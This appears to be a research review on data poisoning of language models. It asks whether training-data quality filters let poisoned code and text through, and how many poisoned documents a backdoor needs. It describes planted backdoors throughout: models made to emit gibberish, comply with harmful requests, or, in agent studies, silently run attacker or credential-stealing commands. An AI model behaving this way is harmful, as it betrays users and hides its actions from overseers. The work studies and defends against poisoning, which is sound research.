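The 1.4-point gap between Poison Fountain and raw GitHub is small enough to be chance in samples of this size. This is strong evidence that these rules don't keep out defective code. The result doesn't count against the idea that filters give attackers an advantage, because rules that keep 95% of clean files can't produce an enrichment ratio above 1.05. Even if the rules favoured polished code, this test could hardly have shown it.

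A ratio near 1 could also result from two effects that cancel out, since the rules may catch some defects but favour Poison Fountain's tidy formatting. The audit helps test this because it compares defective and sound files that both come from Poison Fountain and look alike. Defective files made up 66.5% of the audited files before filtering and 65.2% of those that passed the rules, a difference of a handful of files. The number of defective files per sound file fell from 1.99 to 1.87, so the enrichment ratio for defects is about 0.94.

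Simple technical checks would not have separated Poison Fountain's code from real code. Its syntax was valid in 99.7% of cases. Only 3.0% of its files tried to import something the checker could not find, compared with 10.0% of files from The Stack. Among Python files that use the standard library, 3.4% of Poison Fountain's and 3.8% of The Stack's referred to a name that doesn't exist in it. By this measure, the fabricated names in some Poison Fountain samples are no more common than the outdated or mistaken names in real code.

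### From the web to a training set

Poison Fountain serves its code to web crawlers, whereas the StarCoder2 pipeline processes files from repositories. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the code as if somebody had uploaded it to GitHub. Their pass rate covers only the steps after collectors take a snapshot of the repository. A pipeline that requires stars might never collect a new repository that has none.

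Finding out whether people have uploaded such code is difficult. Every defect the readers confirmed appeared exactly once in the 2,000 responses, so none of them is a recurring mistake that we could search for in public code. The parts that do recur are real names and licence notices, which also occur in ordinary code.

Zhang and colleagues could better trace the output on the web through Common Crawl, the public web archive from which FineWeb and DCLM take their pages. They examined eight web addresses that community members had disclosed as sources of generated content, and three had output in the archive. Between January and June 2026, the archive captured pages from those three addresses 704 times and stored 564 distinct documents.

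Only 14 of those documents came from Poison Fountain, ten of them code and four text. Another 495 came from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and the rest came from a maze built by a blogger. The tools' developers ran all three addresses themselves. The archive had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site in the group. This evidence suggests that Poison Fountain's reach was tiny in the first half of 2026, though the search could find only disclosed addresses.

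All ten archived code documents passed the StarCoder2 rules. With so few documents, the true pass rate could be as low as 72%, but the result is consistent with the 93.6% pass rate in the larger sample.

FineWeb, a dataset of filtered web text, ends with crawls from June 2025, before Poison Fountain began, but it does contain a page from the Nepenthes maze. Two of the crawls had captured 36 maze pages in total, and Zhang and colleagues found one in the FineWeb documents from those crawls. Their reproduction of FineWeb's pipeline keeps 3.0% of archived maze pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to survive. This is a useful check on the method, since most of the study's other pass rates also come from reproduced pipelines.

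### The same file with and without poison

Poison Fountain's files have no clean originals, so comparing them with GitHub files can't separate the effect of the poison from other differences between the files. In three published attacks, each poisoned document does have a clean counterpart, and Zhang and colleagues ran both versions through the filters.

One of the attacks, TrojanPuzzle (2024), plants a backdoor in code-completion models. The test used three variants of it, each with 60 pairs of poisoned and clean files. In the StarCoder2 pipeline, the poisoned files had pass rates 0 to 3.3 percentage points lower than their clean versions, a difference of at most two files per variant.

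Zhang and colleagues report the differences but not the underlying pass rates, so the enrichment ratio depends on the pass rate we assume for clean files. The ratio lies between 0.97 and 1 if 95% of them passed, and between 0.93 and 1 if only half did. Either way, the heuristic filters passed backdoored files almost as often as clean ones, and earlier research had shown that the backdoor works.

The Gopher rules, a widely used set of heuristic filters for web text, did favour the poisoned code, passing the poisoned TrojanPuzzle files at a rate 8.3 to 10 percentage points higher than the clean ones. The attack adds material to each file, and some of the clean files were too short to pass. A code pipeline would not normally use these rules, so the result matters little in practice, but it does show that poison can raise the pass rate even when nobody designed it to look good.

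The two other attacks involve text. One hides a rare word in film reviews so that a model misjudges them. Its poisoned reviews passed the three text pipelines exactly as often as the clean ones, but 3.4 points less often when Zhang and colleagues added a filter for unpredictable wording, which the published pipelines don't use. The other attack, SUDO, plants a backdoor that makes a chatbot answer harmful requests. Depending on the pipeline, its poisoned documents passed between 5.9 points less often and 6.4 points more often than the clean ones. FineWeb-Edu's learned classifier scored SUDO's harmful answers almost the same as the polite refusals they replaced, with averages of 0.93 and 0.95.

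### Learned classifiers and Poison Fountain's text

FineWeb-Edu's classifier also scored Poison Fountain's text, and gave it an average of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for ordinary FineWeb pages. The usual threshold for keeping a document is 3, so the typical document in either group would fail by a wide margin. An attacker needs documents that score above 3, but the averages don't show how many do, so they can't be used to calculate an enrichment ratio.

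The results for DCLM's classifier are more useful because they are pass rates. The classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its keep threshold, compared with only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. This enrichment ratio of 3.8 is by far the study's largest for any learned classifier on Poison Fountain.

Only 0.1% of Poison Fountain's text survived the complete DCLM pipeline, or one of 968 documents. About 412 passed the classifier when Zhang and colleagues ran it on every document directly. In the pipeline, the classifier comes last, after text extraction, heuristic filters and deduplication, so those earlier steps must have removed nearly all of the 412 before the classifier could score them.

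One Gopher rule, which requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the removals of Poison Fountain's text. Technical documentation probably breaks this rule because it is full of numbers and free-standing symbols. The rule does not check whether the text is true, and it removed genuine documentation at an even higher rate.

For the whole DCLM pipeline, the ratio against the raw crawl is about 0.5, but this estimate is based on one surviving Poison Fountain document and three or four ordinary pages. This protection is unreliable, because someone who wrote false text in a more conventional format would avoid the rule and keep whatever advantage the classifier gives. Code may not get even this accidental protection, since StarCoder2's rules let nearly everything through. If a learned code classifier had a ratio of 2 for some kind of poisoned file, adding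 rules with a ratio of 0.99 would leave the combined ratio at about 2.

### How genre changes the answer

Even the 3.8 may have little to do with poison. Of the 50 text samples that Zhang and colleagues examined, 41 were written as technical documentation and 7 as news, while the raw crawl also contains shops, forums, adverts and other kinds of pages. DCLM's classifier learned from answered questions and simple explanations, so it may well score any documentation above an average web page, whether or not the documentation is accurate.

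To see how much genre matters, the researchers ran 2,000 real documentation pages of similar length through the same text pipelines. The table gives Poison Fountain's pass rate, then each comparison group's pass rate with the resulting enrichment ratio in brackets.

| Text pipeline | Poison Fountain text | All raw crawl pages | English raw crawl pages | Real technical documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
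| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% (1.5) | 33.2% (0.4) | 0.3% (43) |
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% (3.3) | 46.8% (1.1) | 55.3% (0.9) |
| DCLM | 0.1% | 0.2% (0.5) | Not reported | 0.2% (0.5) |

FineWeb and C4 use heuristic filters and language identification here, while DCLM adds its learned classifier. Compared with English pages, Poison Fountain seems to be disfavoured by FineWeb's pipeline. Compared with all raw pages, it seems to be favoured, but only 28.1% of the raw crawl is in English, and the pipeline discards the rest for its language alone.

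The ratio of 43 is also misleading because Poison Fountain's surviving text included news and other formats, which pass more easily than documentation. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the text written as documentation, FineWeb kept 1.6% of it, which lowers the ratio to about 5. Even this lower ratio depends on very few pages, because 0.3% of 2,000 is six.

C4 gives the steadiest comparison because it keeps about half of both kinds of documentation, so the ratio is close to 1, as expected under the indifference view. The corresponding test for the DCLM classifier would be to score the real documentation directly. If the classifier accepted about 40% of that too, the apparent advantage of poisoned text would disappear.

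Comparing documents within Poison Fountain's own text avoids some of these problems. FineWeb's pipeline kept 27 of the 158 audited text documents, and 23 of the 27 were defective. It kept 21% of the defective documents and 8% of the sound ones, an enrichment ratio of 2.5. Because only four sound documents passed, this difference could easily be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues' confidence interval for the defective share of the kept documents includes the share before filtering.

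Graf and colleagues report the other whole-pipeline comparison that includes a learned quality classifier. After text extraction, 5.5% of pages with a poisoned comment survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with natural comments. The ratio is 0.76, but the difference was not significant. The pipeline was strict enough to reveal a large advantage for poisoned pages, since the ratio could have been nearly 14. However, the attacker had not written most of the text on each page.

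### When poison looks like nonsense

In *Winter Soldier*, by contrast, Bouaziz and colleagues ran their poisoned documents through one of Nvidia's NemoCurator classifiers for web text, which sorts documents into low, medium and high quality. It rated every poisoned document low. If a developer discarded the low group, none of the poison would remain, so the enrichment ratio would be 0 however much clean text passed.

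The poison was easy to recognise because of how Bouaziz and colleagues made it. Their secret prompt and secret response were random sequences of tokens. Each poisoned document also began as random tokens, and a program then adjusted it to maximise

cos(∇L_secret, ∇L_poison)

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which training on a text changes the model's internal numbers. A cosine near 1 means that training on the poison changes them in almost the same direction as training on the secret would. The formula does not reward grammar, meaning or normal spelling, so optimising it did not steer the tokens towards forming sentences.

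Bouaziz and colleagues also suggest a filter based on perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. They report an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison. On the usual scale, that would mean very predictable text, which seems unlikely for a jumble of word fragments, so the figure may be a logarithm.

Learned classifiers can fail to stop even gibberish. Iocaine, a crawler maze similar to Nepenthes, generates pages of titles, metadata, links and strings of words, with no article. When Zhang and colleagues scored this output directly with DCLM's classifier, 89.7% of it was above the keep threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. That is an enrichment ratio of 8, close to the maximum possible. None of the output survived the full pipeline, because language identification removed 93.9% and the Gopher rules removed the rest.

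DCLM's classifier averages over words and short phrases, while the NemoCurator model is an encoder that reads text in order, which may help it detect when words don't form sentences. The classifiers' training examples and the two kinds of nonsense also differ, so the reason for the contrast remains uncertain. DCLM's classifier did reject every page of another artificial maze, whose nonsense text imitated Victorian scientific prose.

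The heuristic filters were just as insensitive to meaning. In a rebuilt version of the blogger's maze, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's text pipeline. When Zhang and colleagues removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed, though both versions were equally meaningless.

### Could an annotator model see the defects?

The quality classifiers for code learn from a language model's ratings, so they can penalise defects only if that model detects them. Zhang and colleagues tested six language models on the 322 documents that people had audited, giving the models the same definitions, examples and rules. The documents were a mixture of code and text, and the task was specifically to find defects.

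The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of documents on which the two sides agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck. The best model, Kimi-K2, agreed with the people on 80% of documents. The people called 68.0% of the documents defective and the model 59.6%, so random labels in those proportions would agree about 53% of the time. That gives (0.80 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.57. The weakest model, GLM-4-32B, reached only 0.16.

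A model can get the overall defect rate right and still misjudge individual documents. GPT-5.4-mini flagged 64.6% of documents, close to the human figure, but it often flagged different documents than the humans did, so its kappa was only 0.48. All six models missed some of the broken logic and misused interfaces, which a reader can recognise only by following the whole document. They did better on false facts and names that don't exist.

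Imperfect labels could still make a useful filter, even though these scores sound poor. The published accuracy and defect rates are enough to estimate what would happen if a developer discarded every document a model flagged.

| Model used as a defect filter | Defective documents that would pass | Sound documents that would pass | Enrichment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 21% | 82% | 0.26 |
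| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 36% | 0.27 |
| GLM-4-32B | 55% | 76% | 0.72 |

Kimi-K2 would reduce the number of defective documents per sound one to about a quarter. Qwen3 would reduce it about as much, but would discard nearly two thirds of the sound documents. These estimates apply only to Poison Fountain's output, and the models might raise many more false alarms on ordinary code. The most capable models might do better, since the six tested were OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini and five openly available models.

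None of these results apply to existing code filters, because their annotator models had different instructions. Stack-Edu's annotator rates code for teaching value. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* uses a language model to rate Python against ten criteria from Google's style guide, such as readability, modularity and naming. Kimi-K2, which agreed best with the people, missed about a fifth of the defective documents even though it was instructed only to find defects. It would probably miss more if it were instructed to rate style.

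### The untested case

No published study appears to have tested a learned code-quality classifier on poisoned or deliberately defective code. Stack-Edu's classifiers, Seed-Coder's scorer and UltraData-Code's networks all lack such a test.

The closest indirect evidence comes from *Train in Vain* (2026), which describes FunPoison, a way for owners of code datasets to spoil them for unauthorised users while keeping the code functional. The Java experiments included a detector trained on labelled examples of the poison, which gave it a large advantage over any quality classifier. Half of the documents were poisoned, and the detector was built on CodeBERT, a language model for code. It still flagged too much harmless code to be of practical use. CodeQL, a program that searches code for known types of flaw, also failed to isolate the poisoned files.

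If a detector trained on examples of this poison can't find it, a quality classifier is unlikely to recognise it as harmful. The classifier could still affect how much of the poison passes the filter. It might give FunPoison's files lower scores because the additions make them clumsy, or higher scores because the additions make them longer.

The same uncertainty applies to Poison Fountain's code. Its multiple functions might earn points for structure, but most of Stack-Edu's rubric scores teaching value, and 130 lines of application code may not resemble a lesson. Some of these files would also exceed the 1,024-token limit of Stack-Edu's C++ classifier. The enrichment ratio against ordinary GitHub files could plausibly be above or below 1.

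Zhang and colleagues know of 109 audited code files that are defective and 55 that seem sound. Scoring all 164 with Stack-Edu's public classifiers, in the languages these cover, would be a first test of whether the filter prefers one group. With so few files, a difference of less than roughly 15 points could be chance if pass rates were about 30%, so a convincing result would need a larger audit. The TrojanPuzzle pairs would provide a second test with little extra work, since each poisoned file comes with a clean version.

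## How much harm a better pass rate could do

A quality classifier that favoured poisoned code would raise the poisoned share of the training data, but the trained model might not behave any worse. That depends largely on whether an attack needs a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain share of the data.

### Number or share?

Researchers used to describe poisoning by its share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, for example, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens of text on which they trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They then trained the models further on clean conversations to turn them into chatbots.

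Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model write gibberish after a trigger, one made it repeat private text from its prompt, and one made it prefer a chosen product or false fact. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish attack was the most potent and still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned.

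All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the text always rose together. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, regardless of the model's size.

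Models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, and still wrote normally without it, when their training data included 250 poisoned documents. No model learned to do this from 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, but this twentyfold difference in share hardly affected the result.

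Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In fine-tuning, the shorter training after pretraining, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on a backdoor for harmful requests.

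### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

Clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so they give the model little evidence against what the poison teaches it to associate with the trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found in fine-tuning experiments that clean documents can even strengthen the association.

Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the original model had produced for other users, the trained copy responded in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned the name, and to none of the others.

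They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the behaviour as

behaviour = a × task + b × trigger

where the task and the trigger are each 1 when present and 0 when absent. Every poisoned example contains both, so the data require only that a + b = 1, and the model may attribute the behaviour mostly to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, which requires a = 0. Then b has to be 1, and the model has learned a backdoor.

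A larger poisoned share can therefore weaken an attack. With 30,000 examples in total, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were. An attacker who publishes files on the open web is unlikely to reach such shares, so adding more poison should still strengthen their attack. The attack also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there was.

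This reasoning doesn't cover attacks without a trigger. If someone wants models to misuse a popular programming library in every program, thousands of clean files that use the library correctly will counteract the poison. The poisoned share of the files that use the library therefore probably matters more than the number of poisoned files. A few dozen bad files might have little effect on what a model learns about a popular library but make up a large part of what it learns about an obscure one. Graf and colleagues similarly expect attackers to find it easier to saturate the text of human languages with little material online.

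### How far the figure of 250 applies

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the experiment, says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as writing backdoored code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

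A more demanding attack needed far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, then trained them further on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command that gives the attacker control. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor never worked at any model size.

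When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the largest model issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the figure was 1.4%.

The documents were about 200 tokens long, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues', but length doesn't explain the gap. Together, the 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, more than the 420,000 that had been enough for gibberish.

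It is harder to tell here whether the number of documents alone decides the outcome. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, Hu and colleagues measured success rates of 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested more thoroughly whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data, though only in fine-tuning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The poisoned examples trained the agent to do its normal work but add a credential-stealing command once the date reached a certain year. Training never installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half of the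 data, but it often did with about 1,000 or more.

The share of poisoned examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models ran the harmful command on at most 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Pallakonda and colleagues assume the attacker trains and publishes the whole model, which gives far more control than publishing a repository.

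### What the filter changes

A filter can increase the number of poisoned examples a model sees only through what the developer does next. If the model goes through everything the filter keeps exactly once,

poisoned examples seen = P × r

where P is the number of poisoned files before filtering and r is their pass rate. If the developer has decided in advance how much to train on, the number is approximately

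poisoned examples seen = T × f × E

where T is the number of files the model processes, counting repeats, f is the poisoned share before filtering, and E is the enrichment ratio.

The invented collection from the first section had a million files, 100 of them poisoned. The table shows how many poisoned examples a model would see under four filtering policies.

| Filter | One pass over all kept files | Training on 100,000 files | Training on 1,000,000 files, with repeats if necessary |
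|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Keeps 20% of clean and 2% of poisoned files | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Keeps 20% of both | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Keeps 20% of clean and 60% of poisoned files | 60 | 30 | 300 |

Even the filter that favours poisoned code exposes the model to less poison than no filter would, provided the model trains on the filtered data only once. If the amount of training is fixed instead, that filter triples the model's exposure to poison.

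Whether a threefold increase matters depends on how close the attack already is to working. If a backdoor needs 250 examples and a neutral filter would let through 30, the biased filter lets through 90 and the attack still fails. If the neutral filter would let through 1,000, the attack works with either filter. For this backdoor, the increase changes the outcome only when a neutral filter would let through between 84 and 249 examples.

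The right-hand column of the table, which goes from 100 to 300, falls in that range. But the 300 come from 60 files that the model sees about five times each, while Souly and colleagues used 250 different documents. Repetition can teach a model something, since Graf and colleagues changed their models' preferences by planting the same 40 question-and-answer pairs over and over in each training run. But Hu and colleagues varied the subject and style of their documents so that the backdoor would work in new situations. Sixty files repeated five times might teach a narrower lesson than 300 different files.

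### Extra weight for high scores

Some developers not only apply a threshold but also give the highest-scoring files more weight in training. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the same 200,040 files but trains on the top-scoring quarter four times and the rest once. If the 60 poisoned files were spread evenly across the scores, 15 would be in the top quarter, and training would include 105 poisoned examples. If 40 were in the top quarter because they look so polished, it would include 180. Poisoned code would then make up about 0.051% of the training examples, five times its share before filtering, compared with 0.03% if the poisoned files were evenly spread.

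Published recipes for code favour high-scoring files, though not always by repeating them. Olmo 3 weighted its sampling towards them, and IMU-1 raised its threshold for the second stage of training, so a file scoring above 4.1 was eligible for both stages and one scoring 3.9 for only the first. In recipes like these, attackers would gain more from very high scores than from just passing a threshold.

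Hu and colleagues observe that large developers increasingly follow pretraining with a phase that gives high-quality data extra weight, and that nobody knows how this affects poison. The timing could matter, because Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data alone. A high-scoring poisoned file that returned in the late phase would counteract this weakening, whereas a low-scoring one would probably not appear again.

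### From web comments to model behaviour

Graf and colleagues traced poison from publication to the trained model, using comments on web pages. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the probability that a comment reaches the training data by multiplying the probabilities of three stages:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

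That is about 0.13%, although their introduction gives 0.15%. They simulated the comments on saved copies of pages and posted nothing on real sites.

The first number may be too high. It is the share of crawled pages with detected comments, but in the breakdown by platform, only about 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the overall probability would fall to about 0.03%.

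If 0.13% of attempts succeed, an attacker would need about 186,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. If the quality classifier had kept every page that reached it, instead of 47.1%, the attacker would still need about 88,000.

Other routes fail before any quality filter is applied. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the pages load their adverts separately.

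To measure the effect on models, they trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text poisoned with claims that one company or product was better than a rival. They tested how often each model considered a statement favouring the attacker's choice more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate, before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of good answers.

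| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before, 0.01% | Before, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After, 0.01% | After, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

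Before tuning, the number of poisoned tokens seems to explain the results somewhat better than their share of the training data does. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on about as many poisoned tokens (284,000) as the 65-million model at 0.01% (260,000). The effects were similar, at 11.1 and 9.5 points, despite the tenfold difference in share. The match was less close for the 150-million model at 0.01% and the 1.3-billion model at 0.001%, which trained on roughly 600,000 and 520,000 poisoned tokens but showed effects of 16.0 and 11.2 points.

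A better pass rate would have gained the attacker almost nothing once the largest model was tuned. A hundred times as much poison increased the effect only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. However, these models are small, and the attack had no trigger. Hu and colleagues' backdoor was more successful in larger models, and training on clean data did not remove it.

Hu and colleagues' results also conflict with Graf and colleagues' comparison of formats, which suggested that natural-looking poison is weaker. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary prose describing the backdoor with imitation chat transcripts that demonstrated it. With the file-path trigger, the prose was far more effective in their largest model, at 92.7% compared with 3.2% for the transcripts. This is evidence against the idea that poison must look odd to work, at least for that kind of backdoor. Neither comparison involved program files.

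### Poison that survives rewriting

In the rewriting test mentioned earlier, Graf and colleagues covered four types of poison. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia, one paragraph at a time.

| Type of poison | What they checked for afterwards | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions | Exact repetition | 1.0% |
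| Complying with harmful requests | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Preferring one company or product | The claim itself | 65.3% |

In the third row, the harmful answers themselves survived in 70% of pages, but a backdoor is of little use without its trigger. The finding that 250 documents were enough applies to gibberish, which is among the easiest behaviours to remove. At a survival rate of 1.2%, about 21,000 such documents would have to reach the rewriting step for 250 to get past it.

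A false claim in fluent prose resembles defective code more closely, since both are readable and wrong. A model rewriting code might fix the mistake or only tidy the code around it. This experiment can't show which is more likely because it used only web pages.

### Measured effects on code models

Most attacks on code models have happened during fine-tuning. In an early example from 2020, Schuster and colleagues attacked two code-completion models, both by adding files to the training data and by fine-tuning finished models. According to *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), the models learned to recommend an insecure form of encryption whenever a program used encryption functions, which made the attack easy to notice.

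Later attacks were more selective. TrojanPuzzle led models to suggest insecure code after fine-tuning on poisoned files. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to misbehave when the prompt mentioned a certain year, and safety training did not remove the behaviour. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* contrasts this with its own backdoor for harmful requests, which was planted during pretraining and removed by similar safety training. Results from fine-tuning may therefore overstate what someone can achieve by publishing files.

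Tran and colleagues used a programmer's formatting style as the trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code model, on poisoned sets of Python examples. When the existing code had the chosen style, the model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in up to 95% of cases. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%. The poisoned sets had about 13,600 to 32,700 examples, depending on the security flaw. In this scenario, the attacker publishes the finished model.

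SilentCall also planted its backdoor during fine-tuning, using conversations about software tasks. The backdoored agents ran the harmful command on at least 99.6% of requests that contained the trigger, and their replies never mentioned it.

Hu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on pretraining, but their poison was prose and chat transcripts, and its effect was a single fixed command. They consider it an open question whether pretraining could plant a backdoor that makes a model write subtle security flaws suited to each program. They also added the poison to web text that had already been filtered, so their success rates don't account for any poison that filtering might have removed.

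In exploratory experiments, Tran and colleagues found that vulnerable code from public repositories worked poorly as poison in fine-tuning. They attribute this to the code's low quality and the variety of things it did. They had a language model write new examples instead, and discarded any with syntax errors or undefined variables. If the same holds in pretraining, the most effective poisoned files may also be the ones that a classifier for clean-looking code would score highly.

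## What would separate clean-looking code from sound code

Curators could add checks that depend less on how code looks. Researchers have measured several of them, mostly on small datasets. Others are only proposals, although developers with secret pipelines may already use some.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens to the files a check flags. Suppose a check flags 95% of poisoned files and 5% of clean ones. In a collection of 100 million files, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag about 238 poisoned files and 5 million clean ones, too many to review by hand. But it would be excellent as an automatic filter, because it would discard only 5% of the clean files and have an enrichment ratio of 5% / 95%, or about 0.05. By comparison, Stack-Edu's Python filter already discards more than half of its tokens. The loss would matter more if the discarded files were mostly of one kind,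 such as security tools.

### Resolving names and running tests

A program can check whether the libraries and functions that a file uses exist. This should catch invented names, but filtering on it could favour poisoned code. Of the files that Zhang and colleagues tested, 10.0% from The Stack and 3.0% from Poison Fountain had an import that their checker could not find. Removing those files would keep 90% of the ordinary code and 97% of the Poison Fountain code, an enrichment ratio of 1.08. Ordinary files often import other parts of their own project, which a checker can't find if it has only one file.

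*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* describes SwallowCode, a Python dataset whose developers filtered files with a linter, a program that checks code for style problems and common errors. They turned off its import warnings because these depend on what is installed on the machine. Even without those warnings, dropping files that scored below 7 out of 10 removed 34.3% of the files with valid syntax.

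SwallowCode's developers also multiplied each linter score by the share of the file that was not comments. A file that scored 8 but was 20% comments dropped to 6.4 and failed the filter. They wanted to remove files that were mostly text, but a similar rule could offset a classifier's preference for comments.

Running the code is a stronger check. A single test would expose the broken temperature function if somebody supplied the right answer. An attacker who publishes a repository also writes its tests, so those can't be trusted. A curator could have a language model write new tests from each function's description, but mistakes in those tests would cause sound code to be removed. Tests of normal behaviour would also miss the unsafe database lookup.

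The processor time needed to run every file depends mainly on how long it takes to install each file's dependencies. For the 575 million Python files that Tu and colleagues collected, one second per file would add up to about 160,000 hours, which a large developer could afford. Five minutes per file would add up to 48 million hours. Many sound files would still fail because they need a database or a password that the curator doesn't have. The pipeline for Mify-Coder already runs some code, but testing every file for correct behaviour would be a much bigger step. Curators could start with the highest-scoring files, since some developers give those extra weight in training.

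### Scanning for security flaws

Static analysers, such as CodeQL, search code for known types of flaw without running it, and they don't need the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) that language models run on. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* covers four attacks and reports that conventional static analysis is enough to detect the planted flaws in three of them. The exception is CodeBreaker, which uses a language model to disguise a flaw until analysers no longer detect it. Its disguised code got past five widely used analysers, including CodeQL.

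Newer language models are much better at finding these disguised flaws. The same paper reports tests of three models on 300 vulnerable code samples covering 15 types of flaw. Half were disguised to evade static analysers and half to evade GPT-4 as well. The table gives the share each model detected when asked to find any flaw and when told which flaw to look for.

| Model | Disguised from analysers: any flaw | Disguised from analysers: named flaw | Disguised from GPT-4: any flaw | Disguised from GPT-4: named flaw |
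|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 67.3% | 12.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 94.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3% | 99.3% | 88.7% | 100% |

Every sample was vulnerable, so a model that labelled all code unsafe would have scored 100%. Before using a model tested this way as a filter, a curator would need to know how often it flags safe code. Curators have reason to be cautious, because Zhang and colleagues tested models whose judgments about defects agreed poorly with people's.

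Language models also take a lot of compute at this scale. SwallowCode's developers needed 19,477 GPU hours to rate 20.8 million files for style with a 70-billion-parameter model, or about 3.4 GPU seconds per file. At that rate, Tu and colleagues' Python files would take about 540,000 GPU hours. A smaller model, a shorter answer or a lightweight first filter would reduce that time.

Even a perfect security scanner would remove some useful code. Honest programmers also write vulnerable code, and a model probably shouldn't learn from most of it. But collections of vulnerable examples help people learn to recognise flaws, and removing all of them might make a model worse at reviewing code.

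### Looking for unnatural code

A backdoor's trigger is often something that an honest programmer would not have written in that place. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, built a detector called KillBadCode on this idea. They train a very simple language model on clean code, for which 2,000 snippets are enough, to predict each token from the three before it. Then they delete one token at a time from every snippet in the suspect dataset, and see whether the rest becomes easier to predict. Each token t gets a total

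Δ(t) = the sum of max(0, H(s) − H(s without t)) over all snippets s that contain t

where H is the model's average surprise per token. One snippet is a poor guide, because many harmless tokens are surprising. A trigger is surprising in snippet after snippet, so its total grows. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and deletes every snippet that contains one of them.

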